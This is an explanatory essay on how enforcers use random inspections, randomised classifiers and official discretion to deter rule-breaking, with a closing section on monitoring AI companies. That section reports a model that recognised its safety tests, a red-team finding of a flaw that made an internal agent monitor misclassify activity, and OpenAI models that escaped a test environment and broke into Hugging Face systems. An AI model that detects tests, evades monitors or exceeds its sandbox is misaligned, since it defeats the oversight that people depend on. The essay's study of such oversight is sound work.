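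The gain from vagueness depends on whether the factory deciding is cautious or hopeful. Suppose an agency says only that the chance of a visit is between zero and one in three. If a breach is worth 20, published odds of one in six would deter nobody, but a cautious factory assumes the worst, expects a fine of 30 and complies. If a breach is worth only 10, the same published odds would deter everybody, but a hopeful factory assumes no inspector will come and starts dumping. Vagueness may therefore help an agency if its real odds are too low to deter, but harm it if they are already high enough.

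Calford and DeAngelo (2020), in *Ambiguity & Enforcement*, reach a similar result for police deciding whether to reveal where their officers are. Police who want to minimise crime should hide this from offenders who dislike uncertainty and reveal it to those who like uncertainty. Police who want to write as many tickets as possible should do the opposite. In a laboratory test, people playing the enforcers came close to the best choice, given how the people they faced felt about uncertainty. Real police rarely know this about offenders, and may be less clear about whether they want fewer offences or more tickets.

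Experiments have not settled how strong the dislike of uncertainty is, or whether it persists when the odds of detection are high. The uncertainty also seems unlikely to last, because a factory that gets about 61 visits a year will soon have a fair idea of the odds, whatever the agency says. Until then, nobody outside the agency can check whether it is inspecting as often as it should, so keeping the odds secret weakens the commitment that makes random inspection work.

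The Rajasthan study offers some support for openness, but only from a simulation. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of drivers' beliefs to the results, then used it to search for the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints per station over at most 120 days.

| What drivers believe at the start | Do police announce the campaign? | Best length | Share of checkpoints on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
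|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs estimated from the experiment | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| Beliefs estimated from the experiment | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| The true odds | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| The true odds | Yes | More than 22 days | 5% to 95% | 100% |

In the model, drivers in Rajasthan at first thought they were unlikely to meet the police, especially on the third road, so a campaign had to last long enough and vary its checkpoints enough to convince them otherwise. Drivers who already knew the odds would understand what a single checkpoint meant. They would also know that every road carried some risk, so the police could concentrate on the busiest road and hold only a few checkpoints elsewhere. Drunk drivers would switch to any road with no chance of a checkpoint as soon as they learned about it.

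The figure of 100% shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on an estimate with a very large margin of error. The model estimates that drivers dread a checkpoint so much that almost any chance of one keeps them sober. The more useful result is that announcing the campaign, but not the nights and places, never made it less effective. This raises the problem of commitment again. Banerjee and colleagues point out that police might be tempted to announce campaigns they never carry out. Drivers would come to expect this and ignore the next announcement.

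### Too few inspectors and other costs

Random checks can't make up for a severe shortage of inspectors, as in the example of the factory that gained 20 a day. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove a similar result for dividing visits between places. Suppose an inspector covers two markets, where a breach is worth 20 to a vendor and the fine is 90. If the inspector has time to give each market a 25% chance of a visit, the expected fine is 22.5, which is enough to deter sales in both. If there is only time for a 15% chance each, the expected fine falls to 13.5 and vendors in both markets will sell. Sending every visit to one market would raise its chance to 30% and its expected fine to 27, which deters sales there but leaves the other market unchecked.

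An agency in this position has to decide which places to give up, and people there may reasonably feel let down. It could rotate the protected market every few months, but vendors would need time to notice each change. Raising the fine to 140 would avoid the choice, since a 15% chance would then be enough, provided the law allows such a fine and vendors could pay it.

Unpredictable visits also cost more than predictable ones. In Chile, the difference was about 10% ($69,190 against $62,900) because the agency had to keep inspectors on call, but the unpredictable visits cost much less per fish saved. Daily monitoring can be even more expensive. A 1993 EPA estimate put the yearly cost of an air monitoring site at about $41,000 with daily samples and $21,000 with one every sixth day. A random schedule with as many samples as the six-day schedule would cost something between those figures if keeping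 staff available cost less than taking the extra samples, which is likely.

An agency may also carry out fewer checks than it planned. Police in Rajasthan held only about 63% of the scheduled checkpoints, and stations assigned three a week fell further short than the others. If an agency plans for odds of one in six but carries out 63% of its visits, the real odds are about one in ten. In the first example, that would cut the expected fine from 15 to 9.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so the factory would start dumping again. Agencies that publish their odds should therefore leave some margin for illness, bad weather and vehicle breakdowns.

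Unpredictable checks also burden law-abiding people. In Rajasthan, the number of cars and motorcycles on the checked roads fell by far more than the number of drunk drivers, who probably made up only 2% or 3% of traffic. Some of the missing drivers may have had no licence, but others may have wanted to avoid the delay. Publishing a calendar of checkpoints would let sober drivers plan around them, but it would also help drunk drivers avoid being caught.

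After the experiment, the Chilean government chose the information campaign instead of expanding the random visits. The campaign had asked shoppers not to buy hake in September, and it cost $4.98 for each fish saved, slightly more than unpredictable visits. In the inspection game's terms, it reduced *b*, the gain from a breach, because vendors had fewer customers for illegal fish. Vendors in areas that had only the campaign didn't hide or "freeze" their hake, because no inspectors came. The government expected vendors to find new ways around the inspections, whereas it could reuse the same posters the next year.

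### Tests that AI models recognise

Random timing doesn't help if the inspected party can tell when it is being inspected. The mystery shoppers in Chile got reliable results because vendors took them for customers. AI developers also need to disguise their tests of how a model behaves, but the disguise sometimes fails. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, sometimes stated during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. A model that behaves well in such a test may be safe, or it may behave better only because it has detected the test, as a vendor does when she sees an inspector's uniform.

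## Letting chance decide the verdict

Random inspection leaves chance out of the verdict, because every factory caught breaking the rules has to pay the fine. An enforcer can also let chance help decide the verdict, for instance by keeping two classifiers and drawing one at random for each case. Two people who do the same thing may then get different verdicts, even though the enforcer examined both. An enforcer might choose this inconsistency because people gain less from gaming the system when they can't know which classifier will judge them.

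### A chance that rises with the score

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies random verdicts based on a single score. The enforcer publishes the chance of passing at each score, and people decide whether a higher score is worth faking. In one example, half the people score 1 and don't deserve to pass, and the other half score 2 and do. Passing adds 1 to a person's payoff, and faking a 2 subtracts 0.5.

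If the enforcer passes only people who score 2, everyone with a 1 fakes a 2 and half the verdicts are wrong. Passing everyone or failing everyone is also wrong half the time. If the enforcer instead always passes a 2 and passes a 1 half the time, faking adds 50 percentage points to the chance of passing. That benefit exactly equals the burden of faking, so nobody gains by it. Everyone who deserves to pass does so, along with half of the others, and 75% of the verdicts are right.

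In general, nobody has a reason to fake a score if the chance of passing, *f*, never rises faster than the cost of faking:

*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) ≤ *c*(*x*, *x*′).

Braverman and Garg judge a classifier by its efficiency, meaning its accuracy minus what deserving people spend on faking. They prove that, under some simple assumptions about costs, a classifier that meets this condition is as efficient as possible.

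The online marketplace from the earlier example had 1,000 sellers with honest scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. It wanted to admit those at 0.7 or above, and faking a higher score cost 5 per unit. It could reject everyone below 0.6, admit everyone above 0.8, and raise the chance of admission steadily in between. Within that range, faking an extra 0.01 would cost a seller 0.05 and raise the chance of admission by 5 percentage points, which is also worth 0.05.

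| Published rule | Undeserving sellers admitted | Deserving sellers rejected | Spent by deserving sellers | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.7 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 87.5% |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Chance rising from 0.6 to 0.8 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 95% |

A chance of admission that rises with the seller's score leads to 50 mistakes on average, while a fixed threshold of 0.9 leads to none if every seller games it as expected. The rising chance is still more efficient, because no honest seller has to buy reviews. It is also more accurate if faking costs only 2 per unit. The best fixed threshold then admits 200 undeserving sellers, whereas a chance that rises from 0 at a score of 0.45 to 1 at 0.95 leads to 125 mistakes.

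But the marketplace would have trouble keeping its promise. Once sellers stop buying reviews, their scores are genuine, and a manager could eliminate all 50 mistakes by quietly switching to a threshold of 0.7. Sellers who expected this would start buying reviews again. Braverman and Garg prove that an enforcer faces this temptation whenever a random classifier is more accurate than the best fixed one. The temptation is greater when there are many enforcers, such as universities choosing students, because each has little effect on how applicants behave.

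Their alternative is to blur the score instead of the verdict, for example by restricting what information the enforcer can see. An enforcer that never receives exact scores can't go back to using them. In some of their examples, a fixed classifier is more accurate with blurred scores than with exact ones, and equally accurate for two groups when gaming takes more money or effort for one than the other.

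### Tossing a coin between two classifiers

Most classifiers use more than one score. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to any number of features and any type of classifier. The enforcer publishes a mixture, which is a list of classifiers and the odds of using each, and makes a new draw for every case. Someone with features *x* then chooses the *z* that maximises

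E[*f*(*z*)] − *c*(*x*, *z*),

where E is the average over the classifiers in the mixture. The best mixture can never be worse than the best single classifier, because using one classifier every time is itself a mixture, with odds of 100%.

Whether mixing helps depends on how people respond. Geary and Gouk identify three ways it reduces gaming, which they call dilution, deterrence and settling. The table illustrates them with two tests, A and B, where a pass is worth 100.

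| Mechanism | Person's position | When one test is always used | When a coin toss picks the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Fails both. Faking costs 30 for either test, 90 for both | Pays 30 and passes | Pays 30 to beat one test and passes half the time |
| Deterrence | Fails both. Faking costs 60 for either test, 120 for both | Pays 60 and passes | Doesn't fake anything, and fails |
| Settling | Passes A but fails B. Faking a pass on both costs 70 | Passes A honestly, or pays 70 if the test is B | Doesn't fake anything, and passes half the time |

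Under dilution, beating one test brings an average gain of 50 − 30 = 20, while beating both brings 100 − 90 = 10. Deterrence works because no sensible person would spend 60 on a 50% chance of winning 100. People who already have a 50% chance settle for it when the other 50% isn't worth 70 to them.

All this can happen to deserving people too. A good applicant who would have paid 60 to get past a badly designed test may now give up. Mixing therefore helps only if it affects more undeserving people than deserving ones. Compared with the average error rate of the two tests used separately, a fifty-fifty mixture reduces errors by

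½(*A* + 2*B* + *C* + *W*).

Each letter is a share of the population, counting undeserving people as positive and deserving people as negative. *A* covers dilution and *W* covers settling. Among people deterred from gaming, *B* covers those who would have gamed either test on its own, and *C* covers those who would have gamed only one. An enforcer should therefore look for two tests that deserving people usually pass without faking anything and that cheaters have to beat in different ways.

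In one of Geary and Gouk's artificial examples, a cluster of undeserving people lies between two groups of deserving ones. The best single threshold between the groups gives the wrong verdict 61% of the time, and a coin toss between two thresholds reduces this to 50%. The example illustrates dilution, but the classifier is not worth using, because half the people deserve to pass and admitting everyone would be just as accurate. A more encouraging example places deserving people in the middle of a ring of undeserving ones. Mixing two curved boundaries then lowers the error rate from 43% to 34%, mainly through deterrence.

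Geary and Gouk also tested decision trees on real records of house prices, borrowers in financial distress and card fraud, with simulated gaming. A mixture of two trees was more accurate than the best single tree, by up to 15 percentage points on house prices, 8 on borrowers and 13 on card fraud. Adding more trees brought little further benefit.

Those gains are for the difficulty of gaming at which mixing helped most. When gaming was too hard for anyone, there was none to deter. When it was very easy, everybody could pass both trees, and accuracy fell to 50% with or without mixing. Mixing helped only in between, where people could beat one tree but not both. Rewording a chatbot request takes almost no effort, so mixing two filters that users can get around by rewording is unlikely to help much.

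### Why pooled results don't reveal the next draw

An enforcer can also make people uncertain by hiding a fixed classifier, but people who share their results can work it out. Geary and Gouk compared a hidden tree with a published mixture in a simulation where people reported their verdicts to one another, with 5% of the reports wrong. At first, the hidden tree did at least as well as the mixture on the card-fraud data and had a larger lead on the other two datasets. But within 100 reports on the card-fraud data, people had learned enough about the tree to push its accuracy below the mixture's.

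The mixture kept its advantage because people couldn't use the reports of past draws to predict the next one. Hiding the mixture's odds as well helped only until people had worked them out. The results were similar for the cautious people in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, who game only if they are certain to pass. But when gaming took little effort, watching other people's results wasn't enough to identify the hidden classifier, so they had to test the system deliberately.

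### When people can try again

All these results assume that each person gets one attempt. If the enforcer judges every attempt afresh and failure is free, people can simply keep trying. When the enforcer catches a method with probability *d* each time, the chance that it works at least once in *n* tries is

1 − *d*<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a method of evasion is caught 80% of the time at random, someone who tries it five times has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). With twenty tries, the chance is about 99%. A fixed classifier returns the same verdict on every repeat, so someone whose method fails has to find a new one.

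If sellers could reapply for free, it would no longer work for the marketplace to make the chance of admission rise with score. A seller with a score of 0.65 has a 25% chance per application, which becomes 76% over five. With unlimited applications, anyone above 0.6 eventually gets in, which amounts to a fixed threshold just above 0.6. Sellers with honest scores down to about 0.4 would then find it worthwhile to fake their way in, and around 300 undeserving sellers would be admitted, more than under the original threshold of 0.7.

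The enforcer can prevent this by penalizing failed attempts. If success is worth 100 and comes 20% of the time, an attempt is worth 20 on average. A penalty above 25 for each failure would deter it, since failures happen 80% of the time and 0.8 × 25 = 20. The philosopher David Lewis makes a similar point about crime in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), where he argues that the law can discourage a second attempt by punishing two attempts more than one. The penalty also falls on innocent people, because a random verdict sometimes goes against them.

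Another solution is to pick a classifier at random for each person and keep using it. Repeating the same attempt then gets the same answer, but the person can learn how that classifier works, and may be able to get a different one by opening another account. Random verdicts work better for decisions such as loans, where a new application takes time and the lender knows who is applying.

### Whether a fixed classifier could do as well

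A better fixed classifier might make the lottery unnecessary. Researchers have studied this question mostly for attackers who make tiny changes to an image or other input so that software misreads it. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, in its model, for any given fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers gives better worst-case protection. Later results seemed to contradict this, but Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues reconcile the two in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023).

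A mixture can beat each of its classifiers if an attacker can fool any one of them but can't fool them all with the same change. Suppose a mixture picks one of three classifiers with equal odds. The enforcer could instead have all three vote, and pass an input if at least one accepts it, if at least two do, or only if all three do. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that the average error rate of these three voting rules under attack equals the mixture's, so at least one of the rules must do as well as the mixture or better.

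For critical decisions, where the same input should always get the same label, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) recommends fixing several random draws in advance and taking a majority vote over them. With enough draws, the vote performs close to the original random classifier.

The voting result applies only when there are two possible verdicts. With three or more, a mixture can sometimes beat every fixed classifier, and Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that randomness can then be crucial.

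It also assumes an attacker who will make any change up to a certain size, however poor the odds. In Braverman and Garg's two-score example, people weigh the cost of faking against the odds of success. No fixed classifier in that example gets more than 50% of verdicts right, while the random one reaches 75% because it makes faking no longer worth the money. So a lottery helps most against people who would give up if they had less to gain from gaming, such as parents wondering whether to buy books for a school application. It helps less against determined attackers, who are also the most likely to keep trying.

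### Equal chances and equal outcomes

Uniform treatment could mean equal chances before a verdict or equal outcomes after it. A random verdict gives people only equal chances. Braverman and Garg note that the law may forbid random verdicts in some settings by requiring the same outcome for applicants with identical features.

Lewis examines the moral question through a more extreme case, in which two people shoot at their enemies with equal malice and one misses by luck. Courts punish the killer far more severely, although both did the same thing. Lewis argues that this amounts to a hidden lottery. He compares it with an open one, in which everyone convicted of attempted murder, whether or not the victim died, draws straws to decide whether they are executed or go free.

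Defenders of the lottery can argue that every convict faces the same odds and chose to commit a crime that carried them. People also accept lotteries as equal treatment when a benefit or burden can't be divided, and courts don't try to equalise suffering by, for example, giving a cheerful convict a longer sentence than a gloomy one. Critics can reply that equally guilty people meet very different fates, and that the state deliberately arranges this. Lewis thinks the defender is winning the argument, but he still suspects that penal lotteries are unjust and admits he can't explain why.

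Random classifiers are harder to defend than Lewis's lottery in one respect. Everyone in the lottery is guilty, so even the losers deserve some punishment. A random classifier uses chance to decide who passes, so some of the losers have done nothing wrong. There also isn't always a shortage that forces the enforcer to turn deserving people away, since the marketplace, for example, has room for every reliable seller.

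But fixed classifiers also treat similar people very differently. With a threshold of 0.7 and no gaming, a seller at 0.699 always fails and one at 0.701 always passes, although the difference may be just error in the score. Under the rising chance, they pass 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Geary and Gouk add that the realistic alternative to randomness is often a strict threshold that its designers know will reject deserving people who can't afford to game it. At a threshold of 0.9, a reliable seller at 0.75 who refuses to buy reviews always fails. Under the rising chance, the same seller passes 75% of the time without spending anything.

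The lottery also spreads its mistakes across different people, unlike a fixed classifier that several organisations share. If five marketplaces each used the rising chance and made their own draws, all five would reject that seller only about one time in a thousand. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts, so separate draws give dishonest people another chance as well as honest ones.

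Harcourt and Meares (2011), in *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, defend using chance to decide whom the police search. They want the police to establish enough suspicion about a group, such as drivers on a particular road, and then stop people within it at random. An innocent driver may have been stopped for no good reason, but there is "a complete absence of bad reasons", because the officer could not choose by race or on a hunch. The driver also avoids the insult of being singled out as a suspect. In 2008, New York police stopped and frisked 531,159 people, and about 90% of those stops led to no arrest or summons. Random stops would spread that burden more widely.

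They accept that a random procedure can still be unfair if the police put every checkpoint in Black neighbourhoods. They also propose compensating innocent people when a checkpoint finds too few offenders to justify the searches.

Their argument only partly supports random verdicts. A lottery between classifiers also keeps out an official's prejudice, provided the classifiers aren't biased. But an innocent driver stopped at a random checkpoint goes free after a few minutes because the verdict depends on what the police find, whereas an innocent person who draws the wrong classifier gets the wrong verdict. An enforcer could limit the harm by using chance only for borderline cases, as the marketplace does between 0.6 and 0.8, and only where a mistake would be minor.

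Evidence about public acceptance is thin, and the closest example comes from military conscription. *Let them Eat Chances* (Wasserman, 1996) cites Jon Elster's account of the American draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970. Both faced challenges because the birth dates came out in clusters, which suggested that officials hadn't mixed the lots properly. The complaint was that the lotteries weren't random enough, not that chance had decided who would serve. This suggests that people who accept a lottery will still want proof that it is fair. Geary and Gouk make a similar point about random classifiers, which may need audits or a publicly checkable source of randomness. The draft example doesn't show that people would accept a lottery to decide a loan or an account ban, because the law already required random selection for the draft and somebody had to serve.

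## Leaving the choice to human judgement

A lottery keeps an official's prejudices out of enforcement, but it also prevents the official from using what she knows. An inspector may have heard from a neighbour that a factory runs its pumps at night, or noticed that it hasn't bought a new filter for two years. Nobody could list every such clue in a rule, and factories would avoid giving any clue that a published rule did list. Discretion, meaning an official's freedom to choose whom to check or how to respond, lets the inspector act on such clues.

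Suppose an inspector covers ten factories and the fine for dumping waste is 90. Dumping is worth 5 a day to eight of the factories and 40 a day to the other two. By Becker's formula, a 6% daily chance of a visit deters each of the eight, but each of the other two requires a 45% chance. If the inspector can make 1.5 visits a day on average and gives every factory the same 15% chance, the two worst offenders keep dumping. If she knows which two they are, she can deter all ten with only 8 × 6% + 2 × 45% = 1.38 visits a day. But if she suspects the wrong two, the worst offenders keep dumping, just as they would with equal odds.

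### What happened when Gujarat doubled its inspections

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied this choice with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the environmental regulator of a state in western India. The board enforces limits on the concentration of pollutants in air and water, and can close a plant or cut off its electricity. Its rules required a minimum number of visits to the plants most likely to pollute, but it was short of staff and made only about half of them.

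The experiment ran from 2009 to 2011 and covered 960 of these plants. Half, chosen at random, got enough extra visits to reach the prescribed minimum, and the Board had to assign those visits at random too. The Board's regional officers continued to choose which of the other 480 to inspect. According to the paper's 2018 supplement, the officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant belonged to, so they had no reason to be more lenient with either.

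The Board was more than twice as likely to inspect the plants in the first group and to cite them for breaking the limits, and the plants noticed the extra attention. But surveyors independent of the Board measured emissions at the end and found compliance only four percentage points higher in the first group than in the second, where about 60% of readings were within the limits. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.087). Average pollution did not fall significantly.

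An earlier version of the paper, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), helps to explain why. Most of the improvement came from plants close to the limit, which had little pollution to cut. The extra visits uncovered many more breaches, but no more plants polluting at over five times the limit. The Board largely reserved its heavy penalties for those plants, and when it closed a plant, the closure typically lasted 24 days. So for a plant at twice the limit, more visits raised the chance of being caught, but the penalty, *F*, was often little more than a letter.

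The experiment can't show whether the extra visits achieved so little because they went to the wrong plants or because extra visits would have done little at any plant. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third group of plants, with extra visits that the Board could direct. They used a model instead. In the 2018 version, the Board has an imperfect signal of how much each plant pollutes and directs its visits to reduce pollution as much as possible. The researchers fitted this model to the experiment's results and estimated that half of the plants would normally get less than one visit a year, while those the Board expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The Board's records show part of this directly, since 44% of the plants without extra visits had less than one a year during the experiment.

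The paper's main result comes from simulations with that model. Visits that the Board chose reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random visits, even though the Board had poor information about pollution. The researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

The threefold figure depends partly on the assumption that officials use their discretion to reduce pollution. The Board's own visits found more extreme polluters than the random visits did, which supports this assumption. However, an inspector looking for bribes would also visit the plants with the most to hide, so the pattern of visits can't rule out corruption. The penalties the Board imposed on extreme polluters suggest that it didn't simply let them pay to avoid punishment.

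### What police officers do with leniency

Florida law bases the fine for speeding only on how far a driver exceeds the limit, but highway patrol officers can reduce it by writing down a lower speed than they observed. Nearly a third of their speeding tickets are for exactly 9 mph over the limit, just below the point where the fine rises by $75, and fewer than 1% are for 8 or 10 mph over.

In *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, Goncalves and Mello (2025) used 1.69 million tickets from 1,960 officers to estimate how this leniency affects road safety. They compared drivers ticketed by strict and lenient officers in the same areas and on the same shifts. A fine $125 higher reduced a driver's chance of committing another traffic offence in the following year by 1.6 percentage points. They then used data on officers who almost always or almost never gave discounts to estimate what would happen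 if officers had no discretion and every ticketed driver paid the full fine.

The first row of the table gives their estimate. The other two rows follow from their figures by arithmetic.

| Fines for ticketed drivers | Change in reoffending, compared with officers' actual choices |
|---|---|
| Everyone pays the full fine | −2.2% |
| A lottery assigns the same number of full fines as officers do | About −1.1% |
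| Everyone gets the discount | About +1.2% |

Treatment is uniform in both the first and last rows, but the results are opposite, so part of the benefit of removing discretion comes from punishing more people harshly. The lottery row isolates the effect of the officers' choices. The lottery does better than the officers because they tend to spare the drivers whom a full fine would influence most. They give full fines to drivers who seem likely to reoffend, but those drivers respond least to punishment. The officers are right about the risk, since with a discounted fine those drivers would reoffend about 15% more often than the ones officers spare.

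Officials in both Gujarat and Florida concentrate on the worst offenders, but discretion can help in Gujarat and hurt in Florida because targeting improves deterrence only when the offenders whom officials single out respond to it. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants had the most pollution to cut, and plants were most likely to install equipment when the pollution board cited them for an extreme reading. Florida's riskiest drivers hardly changed their behaviour.

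Goncalves and Mello take no firm position on whether the officers are wrong. Many people would think it fair for a driver with a bad record to pay more than one who made a single mistake, even if this leads to slightly more speeding. The estimate covers only drivers who had already received a ticket. It doesn't show whether other drivers would slow down if they heard that officers no longer gave discounts, or whether officers who couldn't give discounts would write fewer tickets.

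Officers show this leniency less often to minority drivers. The news site Quartz reported that about 35% of white drivers' speeding tickets were for 9 mph over the limit, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. In an earlier paper, *A Few Bad Apples?* (2018), Goncalves and Mello traced all of the discrimination they found to 40% of the officers. The American Economic Association (2021), which published the final version, puts the share of officers at nearly half.

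Goncalves told Quartz that the gap would shrink only slightly if every officer treated minority drivers as they treat white ones, because leniency also varies from region to region. A driver stopped by an even-handed officer can therefore still be treated more harshly than a driver elsewhere in the state. The 2018 paper suggests moving lenient officers to different areas, which would reduce the disparity without taking away anyone's discretion. Automation would reduce it further, as the comparison of camera tickets with police stops in Chicago also suggests, but a camera can't tell a driver rushing to hospital from one who is merely late.

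### Judgement sets the odds and chance sets the date

The Gujarat results are compatible with the evidence for random inspections from Chile and Rajasthan, because the experiments used chance for different purposes. In Gujarat, the extra visits went to randomly chosen plants. In Chile and Rajasthan, randomness made the time or place of a check hard to foresee. An agency can use judgement to choose which plants get extra visits and still randomise the time or place of its checks.

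The inspector with ten factories does this if she gives two of them a 45% chance each of a visit on any day and the other eight a 6% chance each, then makes a separate random draw for each factory every morning. All ten comply every day. If she made the same number of visits on dates the factories knew, each would comply only when it expected her, and on an average day 1.38 of the ten would comply.

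Rajasthan's police came close to combining judgement with chance, since their rotating checkpoints moved at random among roads that each station head had picked. But every station head picked roads, so the experiment can't show how much the officers' knowledge contributed. The Chilean researchers didn't let inspectors set different odds for vendors they suspected. No researchers in these experiments compared the combination of targeted odds and random dates with each method alone.

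An agency also has reason to keep some visits random. If officials visit only the plants they already suspect, they never learn which of the others are breaking the rules. If they find breaches at 30 of 200 randomly chosen plants, they can estimate that about 15% of all plants are breaking the rules, give or take five percentage points.

Those random visits can also expose bad judgement. If an official finds breaches no more often on visits she chooses than on random ones, her choices add nothing to detection. If she visits one neighbourhood's factories twice as often but finds breaches there half as often, her manager should ask why. However, a low hit rate may mean that her visits have deterred people. Comparing plants that she and her colleagues suspect equally, but visit at different rates, would help to show whether deterrence or bad judgement explains the low rate.

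Targeted odds are harder to publish than equal ones. Telling a factory that it has a 45% chance of a visit reveals that the agency suspects it, and may help it work out why. The agency can still publish the total number of visits and a minimum chance for everyone, such as 6%. Outsiders could then check that nobody is exempt, but they would have to trust the agency, or an auditor with access to its files, about who gets more than the minimum.

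### People beside the filters and inside AI companies

Automated monitoring at AI companies also leaves room for judgement and chance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding misbehaviour by deployed models, in which other models grade large numbers of transcripts and people read a smaller sample. A human investigator might see that twenty harmless-looking transcripts belong to one harmful project, which a filter that scores each transcript separately would miss. Some of the sample should come from transcripts the software did not flag, because people who read only flagged transcripts will never find what it overlooks.

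Charnock and colleagues focus mainly on a broader use of judgement, which they call an embedded assessment, in which outside experts work within an AI company with access like an employee's. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. These risks can also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, which testing the finished model alone won't reveal.

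The first such assessment took place in March 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks. The evaluator attacked part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. One caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, which made it much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a standard test written by outsiders would probably have missed it.

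That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. Both visits found useful information, but neither was compared with a fixed checklist or randomly chosen tests, so they offer much weaker evidence for discretion than an experiment like Gujarat's could.

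Evaluators could come whenever the company invites them, at regular intervals, after an incident or without warning. Charnock and colleagues recommend that they stay continuously, so that the company can't wait for them to leave before breaking a rule. Staff may still censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators can't see, much as Chilean vendors moved their fish to a cooler. It is therefore still useful for evaluators to choose at short notice what to examine. The paper also suggests testing a random sample of the environments in which a company trains its models, to see whether they reward cheating. Evaluators could take most of their sample from environments they suspect and the rest at random.

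In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that in the company's own risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), who quotes the line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes it as an admission that a long report can be incomplete. Amodei said that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wanted legislation to include them.

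OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise, and the company signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### Capture and uneven treatment

Evaluators who depend on a company may become reluctant to criticise it, a problem known as capture. Gujarat provides evidence of this too. Some plants there chose and paid the auditors for their mandatory yearly environmental audits. *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that this encouraged corruption and false reports of emissions. Who could reward the auditors mattered more than their freedom to use their judgement. Independent auditors reported more accurately,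 and plants responded by cutting pollution.

AI companies that choose their own evaluators create a similar dependence, even if nobody is dishonest. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and few organisations are qualified to replace one that leaves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Apollo has an interest in this because it has been preparing to do such work, but the evidence from Gujarat supports its concern.

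The terms of an assessment can reduce capture or make it worse. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and to keep editorial control, while the company may remove only sensitive information. They also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the findings come out, which could defeat the purpose. They propose a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor, to protect trade secrets. A rule they cite for American bank examiners does more to prevent capture, by barring certain senior examiners from paid work for a bank they have supervised until a year has passed.

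Voluntary assessments also treat companies unequally. A company that invites evaluators in may suffer bad publicity or legal trouble over what they find, while one that refuses keeps its problems hidden. A law could require every company to give evaluators access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Two rival bills would leave the testing to independent organisations.

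Government evaluators wouldn't depend on a company for their fees, though they might still hope for a job there. They could disagree with one another, as the magistrates in Harris County did, so a model that passed at one company would have failed at another. Moving evaluators between companies at random would make it harder for a company to cultivate a friendly evaluator, and would spread strict and lenient evaluators more evenly. But with each move, an evaluator would lose some of the inside knowledge that makes embedded evaluators useful. Having a second team judge a sample of the same evidence would reveal disagreements without moving anyone.

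The draft bill combines fixed requirements with discretion. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could also block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, calls this emergency power "targeted" and promises strong due process. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately. For up to 18 months, the Secretary might therefore be able to block models before companies had the standards that would help them predict when this would happen.
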